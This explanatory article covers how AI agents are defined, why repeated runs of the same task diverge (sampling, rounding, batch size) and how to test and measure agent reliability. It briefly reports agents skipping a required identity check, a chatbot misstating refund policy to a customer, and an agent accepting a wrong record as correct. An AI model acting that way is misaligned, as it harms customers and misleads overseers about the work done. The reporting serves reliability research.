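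Other accounts require planning or lasting memory. To separate agents from chatbots, document search and older automation, *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous agent as a system in which a model keeps state between interactions, makes multi-step plans, uses tools, and can act without approval at each step. Willison sees no need to require memory separately, since earlier steps stay in the context and a developer can add long-term memory as another tool.

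Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that a model, memory, tools and goals aren't enough to make a system an agent, because it can have them all and still fail to organise its behaviour around an aim. He says an agent needs at least perception, intent, a weighing of what matters in the situation, constraint and feedback. He is mainly interested in always-on assistants, which have to judge whether to act at all, unlike a refund agent that starts when a customer writes.

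The older definitions of an agent don't mention language models, because they date from the 1990s. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, according to the summary in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings's weak notion of agency covers systems that operate on their own, interact with other agents, respond to their environment and take the initiative. Their stronger notion adds human-like properties such as beliefs and intentions.

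*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) updates this view. It defines an agent as a system that interacts with its environment in a continuing loop to pursue a goal, whether the system runs on rules or a language model. This definition excludes single model calls and scripts that can't adjust to what they observe.

### Whether the word is too diluted to use

Bent (2025) argues in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that the variety of meanings does damage. For example, one paper uses "agents" to mean language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while another from the same AI conference uses it to mean systems that learn to play hide and seek by trial and error. Tests of "agents" therefore measure different things, and Bent worries that lawmakers will adopt whichever definition they come across.

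The complaint is old. The earliest indexed AI paper Bent found that uses the word "agent", from 1973, describes one that "plays a role on cue according to a script", which is nearly the opposite of today's meaning. Carl Hewitt, who co-wrote that paper, later said that the question of what an agent is embarrassed AI researchers. Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" could become a "noise term".

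Bent proposes that an agent must, at minimum, change its environment in a measurable way, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. Systems that meet all three requirements can then be graded on five scales: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, consistency over time, learning, and autonomy.

Her examples show how hard it is to apply such a test consistently. She excludes expert systems, which apply fixed rules written by specialists, partly because they don't learn. But learning isn't one of the three requirements, and she accepts a robot vacuum cleaner that, by her description, can't improve with experience.

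There is also evidence that the word "agent" has become more precise for systems built on language models. Weber compared 22 of these systems and found that companies use their labels fairly consistently. "Copilot" usually means that a model picks one prepared function at a time and the user sees each result. Companies tend to switch to "agent" for products that plan and carry out several steps and show only the outcome. Weber classified the systems alone, relied heavily on companies' own descriptions, and didn't choose a representative sample. Even so, the finding supports Willison's view that people who build these systems now mean roughly the same thing by the word. Bent's objection remains strong for research and legislation that also cover other kinds of AI.

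### Grading autonomy by the user's role

Feng and colleagues grade agents by how much they involve the user, rather than drawing a single dividing line. In the table, the user is an employee who hands the kettle case to the agent.

| Level | Role of the user | How the refund might work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The employee handles the case and asks the agent to summarise the courier's record |
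| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the employee can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work but asks whether a crushed carton counts as damage |
| 4 | Approver | The agent prepares the refund and the employee approves it |
| 5 | Observer | The agent issues the refund, and the employee can only read the log or switch it off |

The model and tools can be the same at every level. The researchers treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capabilities. A highly capable agent that has to consult its user before every action has low autonomy, while one that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised. The level can also vary within one system. If the shop requires an employee's approval for refunds over $100, its agent operates at level 5 when refunding the kettle and level 4 when refunding a $300 coffee machine.

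Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent will operate. To find that level, testers would first run the agent without help and then gradually increase a user's involvement until it passed. The agent would need a new certificate whenever the developer changed its tools or environment.

A certificate can't ensure that people play their assigned role, however. The researchers ask how to stop approvers from clicking "yes" without reading. If approvers do that, a level 4 agent works much like a level 5 agent. Level numbers also mean different things in different schemes. On the five-level scale that Li and colleagues use, level 4 describes an agent that breaks down a complex goal and completes it from start to finish.

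### Four borderline cases

Four systems show where the definitions disagree:

- A chat assistant whose model can request one web search and then has to answer.
- A script that runs every night, has a model label the day's product reviews as positive or negative, and saves the labels.
- A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C.
- The coding agent that repaired the shop's refund script.

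Few of the definitions' authors discuss these exact cases, so most of the answers below come from applying their wording.

| Definition | Chat assistant | Nightly script | Thermostat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | No, a workflow | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Probably not | No | No | Yes |
| Willison | No | No | No | Yes |
| Weber | Yes | The model call is an agent | No | Yes |
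| Li and colleagues | No | No | No | Depends on memory and approvals |
| Bent | No | No | No | Yes, if it keeps track of state |
| Russell and Norvig | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chat assistant comes closest to the line. Its model chooses whether to search and what to search for, and the harness carries out the search, but the result can only change the wording of the answer. The assistant therefore doesn't meet the last part of the working definition, which requires the model to use results to choose its next action. Anthropic calls a model with tools an "augmented LLM", and Willison commented that using "agent" for this alone "never felt right". If a developer raised the limit from one search to five, the assistant would qualify as an agent, even if it still searched only once for most questions.

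The definitions disagree about the nightly script because they differ on whether "agent" describes a part of a system or the whole. Under Weber's definition, the model call is an agent, but Weber would class the complete system as a workflow. Under the other recent definitions, nothing in the script is an agent, since code fixes every step.

A thermostat qualifies as an agent under Russell and Norvig's broad wording because it senses the temperature and acts on the heating. It also pursues a goal in the sense used in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that began in the 1940s. Ferreira credits cybernetics with showing that a machine can be goal-directed if it senses a gap between the current state and a target and acts to reduce it. But a thermostat cannot weigh what matters in a situation, so it does not meet Ferreira's own minimum for an agent.

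A thermostat may also fall short of Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency, since it doesn't interact with other agents. Russell and Norvig's answer is unclear too. Bent reports a longer list from their textbook that includes adapting to change and creating goals, and a thermostat does neither. Their broader definition suits a textbook that covers every kind of AI, but it is less useful to the shop because the original refund script would also count as an agent.

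Every definition can include the coding agent, but Li and colleagues and Bent require state that lasts between interactions. If an interaction means one step of a run, the context provides this state. If it means a whole run, the agent needs a file of notes or some other memory. Li and colleagues also require that the agent can act without approval at each step. If a programmer switched on approval for every command, the agent would no longer count as autonomous under their definition, although the model, the tools and the loop would be the same. Feng and colleagues would instead give it a lower level of autonomy.

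The name matters little to someone building a system, since the choice between a workflow and an agent affects cost and reliability whatever the developer calls them. The definition matters once a rule uses the word "agent". Suppose the shop decides that an employee must approve every refund by an "agent". Under Anthropic's definition, the refund workflow would be exempt, even though it also pays out money based on a model's reading of a driver's note. Under Weber's definition, the rule might cover a chat assistant that can't issue refunds. The shop could avoid both problems by requiring approval for any refund that depends on a model's output.

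## Why the same task can run differently each time

The shop's refund script gives the same answer if it is run twice on the same order. The agent can receive the same message, policy and order record twice, yet refund the kettle the first time and pass the case to an employee the second. One reason is that the provider's software picks the model's output partly at random. But runs can differ even after a developer has turned this randomness off.

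### Chance in the choice of tokens

Each time the model produces a token, it first gives every candidate token a score. The provider's software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities:

```text
P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / sum over all j of exp(z_j / T)
```

`z_i` is the score of candidate `i`, and `T` is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. Suppose that only two tokens are plausible after the order lookup. One begins a tool call and has a score of 2.0. The other begins a message to the customer and has a score of 1.9.

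| Temperature | Tool call (score 2.0) | Message (score 1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. Above zero, lowering the temperature makes the top token more likely, but with scores this close the temperature has to be very low to make much difference. If the scores were 5.0 and 1.0, the top token would already have a probability of 98% at temperature 1. Chance therefore matters most at the few points in a run where two candidates have nearly equal scores.

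A random draw can still be repeatable. Computers usually calculate "random" numbers from a starting number, called the seed, and the same seed gives the same series of draws. Cohere's *predictable outputs* shows developers how to get identical text from two requests by sending the same seed with both. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) says developers can also set a seed for each request in SGLang, a program for running models on one's own servers, and get repeatable output even above temperature 0.

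Developers who build an agent on the newest Claude models can't set the temperature to 0. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, gives a default temperature of 1.0 and a range from 0 to 1. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out the temperature setting, along with two others that limit which tokens the model can choose from, because some values return an error. The earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also reject any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's release notes.

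### Rounding at temperature 0

Even at temperature 0, where that setting is available, a model's output can vary between identical requests. The model always picks the token with the highest score at this setting, but the scores can change slightly from one request to the next. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change is enough to alter which one it picks.

The changes come from rounding. Computers store most of the numbers inside a model in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. They round after every addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions. For example, suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it gets 1234 and rounds to 1230. Adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1238 and rounds to 1240.

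*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a more extreme example. Adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to the true answer of zero.

A graphics chip divides its work among many cores, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that the software for running language models rarely adds their results in the order they finish. Engineers often blame parallel hardware when the order of addition changes between two identical requests, because the fastest core can differ each time. But when the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, every result was identical to the last digit.

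The company found that the cause was how servers group many customers' requests into batches. When the batch is large, each core can do all the additions for its own share of the requests. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one long sum into parts, give the parts to different cores and add up the subtotals. This is faster, but it changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. SGLang's *deterministic inference* also names varying batch sizes as the main cause.

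The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, so the shop's agent could get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight. Other customers' requests affect only the rounding, and no text passes from one request to another. The server would return identical outputs for an identical set of requests, but no single customer can arrange that.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to a statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918. At token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", both of which are correct. Later splits brought the number of different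 answers to 80.

The company then changed the software to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. This is strong evidence that batch size was the cause, because the model, the request and the temperature were the same in both tests.

### The cost of repeatable output

Adding numbers in a fixed order is slower than letting the order vary. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short answers from a smaller Qwen model on one graphics chip. The usual software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55, and an improved version took 42, which is 61.5% longer than the original. LMSYS later built on this work in SGLang and reduced the average slowdown to 34.35%.

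The method has since become an optional mode in vLLM, another widely used program for running models. vLLM's *batch invariance* page lists the supported chips, which include fairly recent ones from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and recommends the mode for uses such as testing and training. Support for a chip doesn't rule out bugs. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by the engineer monishver11, traces an unreliable test in vLLM's own test suite to a failure of this mode on Nvidia's L4 chips.

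Engineering on one server can't remove every limit on repeatable output. Thinking Machines Lab notes that different chips or software versions may give different results, even if each gives the same result every time. A company that uses a model through a provider's API also depends on the provider to offer a mode with repeatable output.

Reinforcement learning gives developers another reason to want identical arithmetic. One program generates the model's attempts at a task and another calculates how to adjust the parameters, and the two may round differently. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's training runs, the model's reward collapsed partway through. It didn't collapse when the two programs produced identical numbers, or when the researchers corrected for the mismatch mathematically.

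But the same kind of training also needs variety. If all eight attempts at the kettle case in the earlier GRPO example were identical, they would all earn the average reward, and the model could learn nothing from comparing them. Giving each attempt its own seed makes the attempts differ while still letting a developer reproduce any of them.

### Changes outside the model

Even if the shop's model always gave the same output for the same context, two runs of the kettle case could differ, because the context includes whatever the tools return. The driver might not upload the note about the crushed carton until the evening, or an employee might refund the order between the agent's first and second steps. In either case, the agent would be right to act differently.

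A timeout can make two runs differ even when the courier's database holds the same information both times. If the harness waits ten seconds for the courier's system, the model gets the driver's note when the reply takes 9.9 seconds, but an error message when it takes 10.1. The reply time may depend on how many other shops are looking up parcels at that moment.

The provider can also change the model. Cohere warns that its behind-the-scenes updates may invalidate a seed, so a request that returned one answer last month may return another today. Results can also change when a developer switches to a new version. Claude models, for example, have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. According to Anthropic's migration guide, the default is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 but high on Claude Fable 5.2. A program that never sets it will keep working after the switch, but its costs, speed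 and results will change.

Some differences between versions are harder to find in a list of settings. Telling Claude Fable 5.1 to answer without deliberating usually worked, but in Anthropic's tests the same instruction didn't stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort and above. At higher effort levels in a coding product, Anthropic also saw Fable 5.2 start additional agents to review its own work, which Fable 5.1 hadn't done on the same tasks.

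The model can change during a run. If a safety filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.2, the developer can have Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5 answer it instead. The replacement gets the conversation but not the reasoning Fable 5.2 had written, so it may continue the task differently than Fable 5.2 would have.

Researchers can remove most of these outside changes in a test. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that worked through a web browser in 23 real business applications, such as accounting and customer-management programs. The researchers ran the applications on their own machines, with fixed versions and data, and restored them to the same starting state before every run. They gave four of the models three attempts at each of 106 tasks. Counting the best of the three attempts instead of a single one raised the average score by about 8 percentage points, so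 some attempts at the same task scored differently even though they began from the same state.

### How a loop enlarges small differences

A different token changes the wording of a chatbot's answer about Feynman, but in an agent's run it can lead to a different tool call, whose result affects every later choice.

In the kettle case, the scores of the two nearly tied tokens after the order lookup differed by only 0.1, but the choice between them could decide whether the customer gets a refund. In one run, the model starts a tool call, reads the driver's note and refunds $80. In the other, it starts a message. Its context at that point shows a delivery 34 days ago and a 30-day limit, so the message is likely to be a polite refusal, after which the run ends.

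Longer runs offer more opportunities to diverge. Suppose that at each of 40 choices, two runs agree with a probability of 0.98, and that the choices are independent. The chance that both runs follow the same path all the way is then:

```text
0.98^40 = 0.45
```

The figure would be 92% for a run with 4 choices and 0.2% for one with 300. In real runs, most choices are almost fixed and a few are near-ties, so the number of near-ties matters more than the number of steps.

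Runs that take different paths can also reach the same result. An agent may issue the correct refund whether it reads the refund policy or the order record first. In the earlier coding example, an agent that began by checking `days_since` would have found the same two bugs in a different order. A tool result can make two runs converge, as when a failing test leads both to the same faulty line.

But some early choices affect everything that follows. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had to record a company, Arcturus Digital, as a customer in an accounting program. It also entered the name of the company's contact, Elena Vasquez, and the program created a customer record for her instead of the company. The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and other entries to her record. When it later checked the balance, the program displayed both names next to the expected $55,000,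 so the agent treated the work as correct. It lost 10 of the task's 33 points because of the mistake.

### A study of 60,000 coding runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much coding agents' results vary across runs with the same setup. It used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the easier of the two coding test sets described earlier.

The researchers tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding), and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, 0 and the one its developers recommend. They ran each of these 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. The 60,000 runs contained 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 per run.

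The table shows two of the models, each in one harness.

| Model and harness | Temperature | Average score | Lowest and highest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% to 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% to 25.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% to 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% to 21.4% |

In each of the 12 combinations, the lowest and highest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature 0 didn't reduce the variation for any model in either harness, and it slightly increased it for some. The overall scores also understate how much individual tasks vary, because a task that fails in one run can be offset by another that happens to succeed.

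Setting the temperature to 0 lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score in nano-agent by 11 points, while Devstral-2's stayed about the same, at 63.5% and 63.8%. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that some randomness in the choice of tokens helps DeepSWE-preview find solutions. A developer who sets the temperature to 0 for consistency could therefore end up with an agent that varies just as much and succeeds less often.

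The researchers also compared the runs token by token and found that two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median divergence came at the fifth token after the instructions at temperature 1.0, and at the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B in the same harness, it came at the ninth and the 32nd. Temperature 0 therefore delayed the divergence by only a few dozen tokens, which is very little in a run with dozens of tool calls.

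In one example, Qwen3-32B worked twice at temperature 0 on the same task, which was to change a part of Django, a toolkit for building websites, that divides long lists into pages. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were the same both times. At token 94, it began a plan to "search for" the relevant code in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, the model guessed which file to look in and searched only that file. In the second, it searched the whole directory.

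Both runs found the right file. The first put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program, and the second put it in the right place and solved the task. The split came before the first tool call, so neither live data nor a slow tool could have caused it. But the split may not have caused the failure. Once the runs had different contexts, they differed in many other ways, and the model might have misplaced the code after the broader search too. Finding out would have required restarting the model many times from each version of token 94 and comparing how often it succeeded.

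The three models are well behind today's best, so the exact spread may not apply to current agents. The test may also have understated the variation, because production agents often shorten or summarise their context and neither harness did. Two summaries of the same run could leave out different facts.

### Agents that operate a computer

Unlike a coding agent, which reads text, an agent that operates a desktop works from screenshots. These can vary in ways that don't matter to a person, such as how far a page has loaded. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, looked for the causes of inconsistency in such agents. They used OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and ran each task three times under each condition.

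The researchers first combined temperature 0 with software that fixes the order of additions, so the model's output no longer depended on chance or batch size. The table compares this setup with ordinary sampling for three small models.

| Model | Sampling: average run | Sampling: all three runs succeed | Repeatable: average run | Repeatable: all three runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
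| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% | 15.2% | 29.0% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% | 22.2% | 29.3% | 16.6% |

Repeatable inference helped two models and harmed the third. More notably, the last two columns still differ. If the runs had been identical, every task would have succeeded three times or not at all, and the two figures would be equal. Since the model's output was fixed for any given screen, the remaining differences presumably came from the screens.

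A second experiment supports this. The researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop that didn't affect the task. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Kimi K2.5, the least consistent of the three at the start, hardly changed.

Unclear instructions caused much of the inconsistency. When a request can be read in several ways, an agent may act on one reading in one run and a different one in the next, and only one of them will pass the test. The researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success. GPT-5 then completed 57.6% of them in all three runs, up from 45.4%, and Claude rose from 61.2% to 67.3%. For both models, the clearer instructions worked slightly better than keeping the old ones and allowing up to five retries, with the agent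 told only that it had failed. The researchers used the scoring code to rewrite the tasks, so they gave more help than most users could. A shop could still make its instructions clearer by stating in its policy whether a crushed carton counts as damage in transit.

Even with clear instructions, an agent can choose a different plan each time, and some plans fail more easily than others. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a model review earlier runs and write a plan for later ones. After two rounds of this, GPT-5's share of tasks with three successes rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round and then mostly recovered. The researchers suspect that the reviews missed some of what Claude had done, because it tends to solve tasks with code whose effects don't show on the screen.

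### A repeatable agent can still be wrong

Inconsistency and error are different problems, though easy to confuse, and an agent can have either without the other. The refund script is consistent but wrongly refuses the kettle refund every time. An agent that words its message differently in each run but always refunds the right amount is inconsistent in a way that hardly matters.

Removing chance can also make an occasional error happen every time. Suppose that in the earlier example the token with a score of 2.0 leads to the wrong action and the one with 1.9 leads to the right one. At temperature 1, the agent takes the right action 47.5% of the time, but at temperature 0 it never does, unless rounding changes the order of the scores. If the right token is slightly ahead instead, removing chance helps the agent, which may partly explain why repeatable inference helped some models and harmed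 others.

Some mistakes recur across runs and even across models. On the task with Arcturus Digital, three of the nine models that Shi and colleagues compared created the wrong type of customer record. The form made this mistake easy to make, so an agent might well have repeated it on another run.

Sensitivity to wording is a separate problem. An agent is repeatable if the same message always leads to the same action, but two customers with the same complaint rarely word it the same way. One writes that the kettle "arrived broken", and another that it "was in pieces when I opened the box". A repeatable agent could always refund the first customer and always refuse the second. Bjarnason and colleagues cite earlier studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation or capital letters shifted models' performance substantially, even though the meaning stayed the same. Fixing the seed or the order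 of additions doesn't prevent this, because the input itself is different.

The shop would need a different test for each problem. It could send an identical case several times to see whether the agent is consistent, compare the outcome with the policy to see whether the agent is right, and reword the same complaint to see whether the agent is sensitive to wording.

### Race conditions and flaky tests

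Ordinary programs aren't always repeatable either. If two employees click "refund" on the same $80 order at the same moment, the program may check for earlier refunds twice before recording either payment, find none, and pay $160. If one click comes a second later, it pays only $80. Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which operation finishes first. Another example is processor cores that add to a shared total as soon as they finish.

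Race conditions are one cause of flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail even though the code hasn't changed. The unreliable test in vLLM was one example, so software meant to make models repeatable has had this problem too.

The difference is partly intent. A race condition is nearly always a defect, and once a programmer finds it, a few lines of code can make the second refund wait for the first. The batch effect could be fixed in a similar way, with some loss of speed. But providers sample tokens on purpose, and turning sampling off lowers the success rate of a model like DeepSWE-preview.

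An agent's runs can also differ in more ways. The race in the refund program decides whether the customer receives $80 or $160, and a programmer can work out both possibilities by reading the code. In the agent, chance can affect which tool the model requests, what arguments it writes and whether it continues at all. Even if the shop removed every source of chance and froze every record, it would know only how the agent handles the messages the shop had already tried, and it couldn't work out the response to a new customer's wording by reading the code.

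## How to test a system whose runs differ

A programmer can test the refund script once on each kind of order, but an agent can pass a test and later fail the same one, even if the shop has changed nothing.

Suppose the shop saves a good run of the kettle case and requires every later run to match it exactly. A run that ends with "Your $80 is on its way" would fail because the saved run ends with "I've refunded $80 for your broken kettle". A run that looks up the order twice would fail too, although the customer gets the right refund in each case.

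In software testing, a "test oracle" is whatever decides if a result is correct. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that correctness in agents is often "distributional rather than point-valued". This means the oracle has to accept any response within an acceptable range while still catching real failures.

A single pass is also weak evidence, since an agent that mishandles the kettle half the time still has a 50% chance of passing. At the usual 95% confidence level, five passes in a row rule out only success rates below about 55%. Twenty in a row rule out rates below 86%, and it takes about 300 to rule out rates below 99%.

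### What a test can check

A test can look at the final state of the database or files, the steps the agent took, or the text it wrote.

| What the test checks | Example in the kettle case | What it can miss | What it can wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | The payment records show one refund of $80 for order 4417 | A rule broken along the way, or a false message | An acceptable outcome that nobody listed |
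| Steps | The agent read the courier's record before the refund | A false message after the right steps | A valid route that nobody expected |
| Text | The message states the right amount | A refund that never happened | Good wording that the grader dislikes |

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a set of tools and a written policy. When the conversation ends, software compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The agent can take any route and use any wording, and the comparison itself needs no judgment.

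An agent can reach the right final state and still break a rule. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that changes the correct booking but skips the identity check because the caller already had the booking reference. The caller was the real customer, but the agent could also skip the check for someone who had guessed a reference. Checking the final state is also a weak test when the agent should refuse a request, because the database should stay unchanged and an agent that crashes immediately would pass too.

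The database also doesn't show what the agent told the customer. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The chatbot hadn't changed any records, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

Checking the steps can catch the skipped identity check. The usual mistake is to require one exact sequence, which rejects good runs for the same reason that comparing them with a saved transcript does. A better test requires only the few steps that matter, such as reading the courier's record before issuing a refund for transit damage. Huo and colleagues note that developers can already inspect recorded runs in several commercial tools, but rarely turn what they look for into automatic tests.

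Text is the hardest to check because code can find the amount in a message but can't easily tell whether the explanation is misleading. People can, but they are slow, so developers often have another language model grade the text. The judge also makes mistakes, which matter most when the problem is rare. Suppose 2% of runs break a rule, and the judge catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the clean runs. Out of 1,000 runs, it would flag 19 violations and 49 clean runs, so 72% of its alarms would be false.

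People can check the judge's work. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of how agents make and recover from errors, used language models to label the errors in recorded runs. Software then checked details such as the order of the steps, and three researchers verified every label by hand. A shop with thousands of runs would have too many to check by hand, but it could check a random sample to estimate how often the judge is wrong. It should also use code instead of a judge for anything code can settle, such as whether the refund was $80.

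### pass@k and pass^k

Once a test can tell success from failure, the shop can run it several times and count the successes. Two measures summarise the result. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every run of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

```text
pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k
pass^k = p^k
```

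An agent with a success rate of 0.8 can look almost perfect or quite poor, depending on the metric. Over five runs, its pass@5, the chance that at least one run succeeds, is 1 - 0.2^5, or 99.97%, while its pass^5, the chance that all five succeed, is 0.8^5, or 33%.

pass@k suits tasks where someone can recognise a good attempt and throw the others away. A programmer with a reliable test can have a coding agent try five times and keep a version that passes. It doesn't suit refunds, because five attempts at the kettle refund could pay the customer five times. If five customers each have a broken kettle, the shop wants all five cases to go right, which is what pass^5 measures. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this reason.

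The true value of p is unknown, so testers estimate both measures from n runs, of which c succeeded:

```text
pass@k ≈ 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)
pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

`C(a, b)` is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. The second formula gives the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. Suppose the agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Of the 252 ways to choose five of those runs, 56 include no failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. The estimate of pass@5 is 100%, because with only two failures every group of five includes a success.

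If the shop repeated the whole experiment many times, the counting formula would be right on average. Putting the observed rate of 0.8 into p^5 gives 33%, but estimates made this way are too high on average. With ten runs, both methods give only a rough estimate.

### Two agents with the same average

An average success rate of 80% can describe two different kinds of agent. Agent A solves the same 80% of tasks every time and never solves the rest. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task.

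| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |

The shop could work with agent A. Testing might show that its failures all involve orders with two parcels, and the shop could then send those cases to an employee. Agent B's failures follow no such pattern, so an employee would have to check every refund to catch the one in five that goes wrong. But agent B can do every task, and a retry often helps where a reliable test exists.

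To tell the two agents apart, testers have to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, because raising the overall average to the fifth power would give 33% for both.

Real agents fall in between. In 2024, Yao and colleagues reported that GPT-4o solved fewer than half of τ-bench's tasks and had a pass^8 below 25% on the retail tasks. Sierra, which created the benchmark, reports early results of about 25% over eight repeats. If every task had been a coin toss, pass^8 would have been 0.4%. The agent must have been able to do some tasks nearly every time, while its success on others depended largely on chance.

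### A study of reliability in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University made the broadest attempt so far to measure such differences. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026.

| Released | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1 | None | Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 |
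| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 |

In late November 2026, the researchers' dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, still listed the same 15 models, so the results don't cover newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

The agents worked on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. GAIA accepts only one short answer to each question. The researchers ran every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. They then repeated the tasks under altered conditions.

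Borrowing from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divided reliability into four dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs have the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs? | Identical runs |
| Robustness | Does the agent still succeed when something incidental changes? | Reworded requests, tool faults, changed data formats |
| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence match its results? | Asking it for a score from 0 to 100 after each task |
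| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | GPT-4o reads each run |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

For each task, outcome consistency depends on the share of runs that succeeded, p:

```text
outcome consistency = (2p - 1)^2
```

The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. With five runs, a 4-1 split scores 0.36 and a 3-2 split scores 0.04. An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave every split a score of 0. The corrected version describes the runs that took place, but slightly overestimates how consistent the agent will be in future. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would average 0.2 over five runs, not 0, because some tasks would come out 4-1 or 5-0 by luck.

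The main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over the two years while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The table gives τ-bench results for an older and a newer model from each of two companies. The results come from the *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages of Princeton's dashboard and, for Google's models, its *Provider* page.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Rewording | Tool faults | Calibration |
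|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

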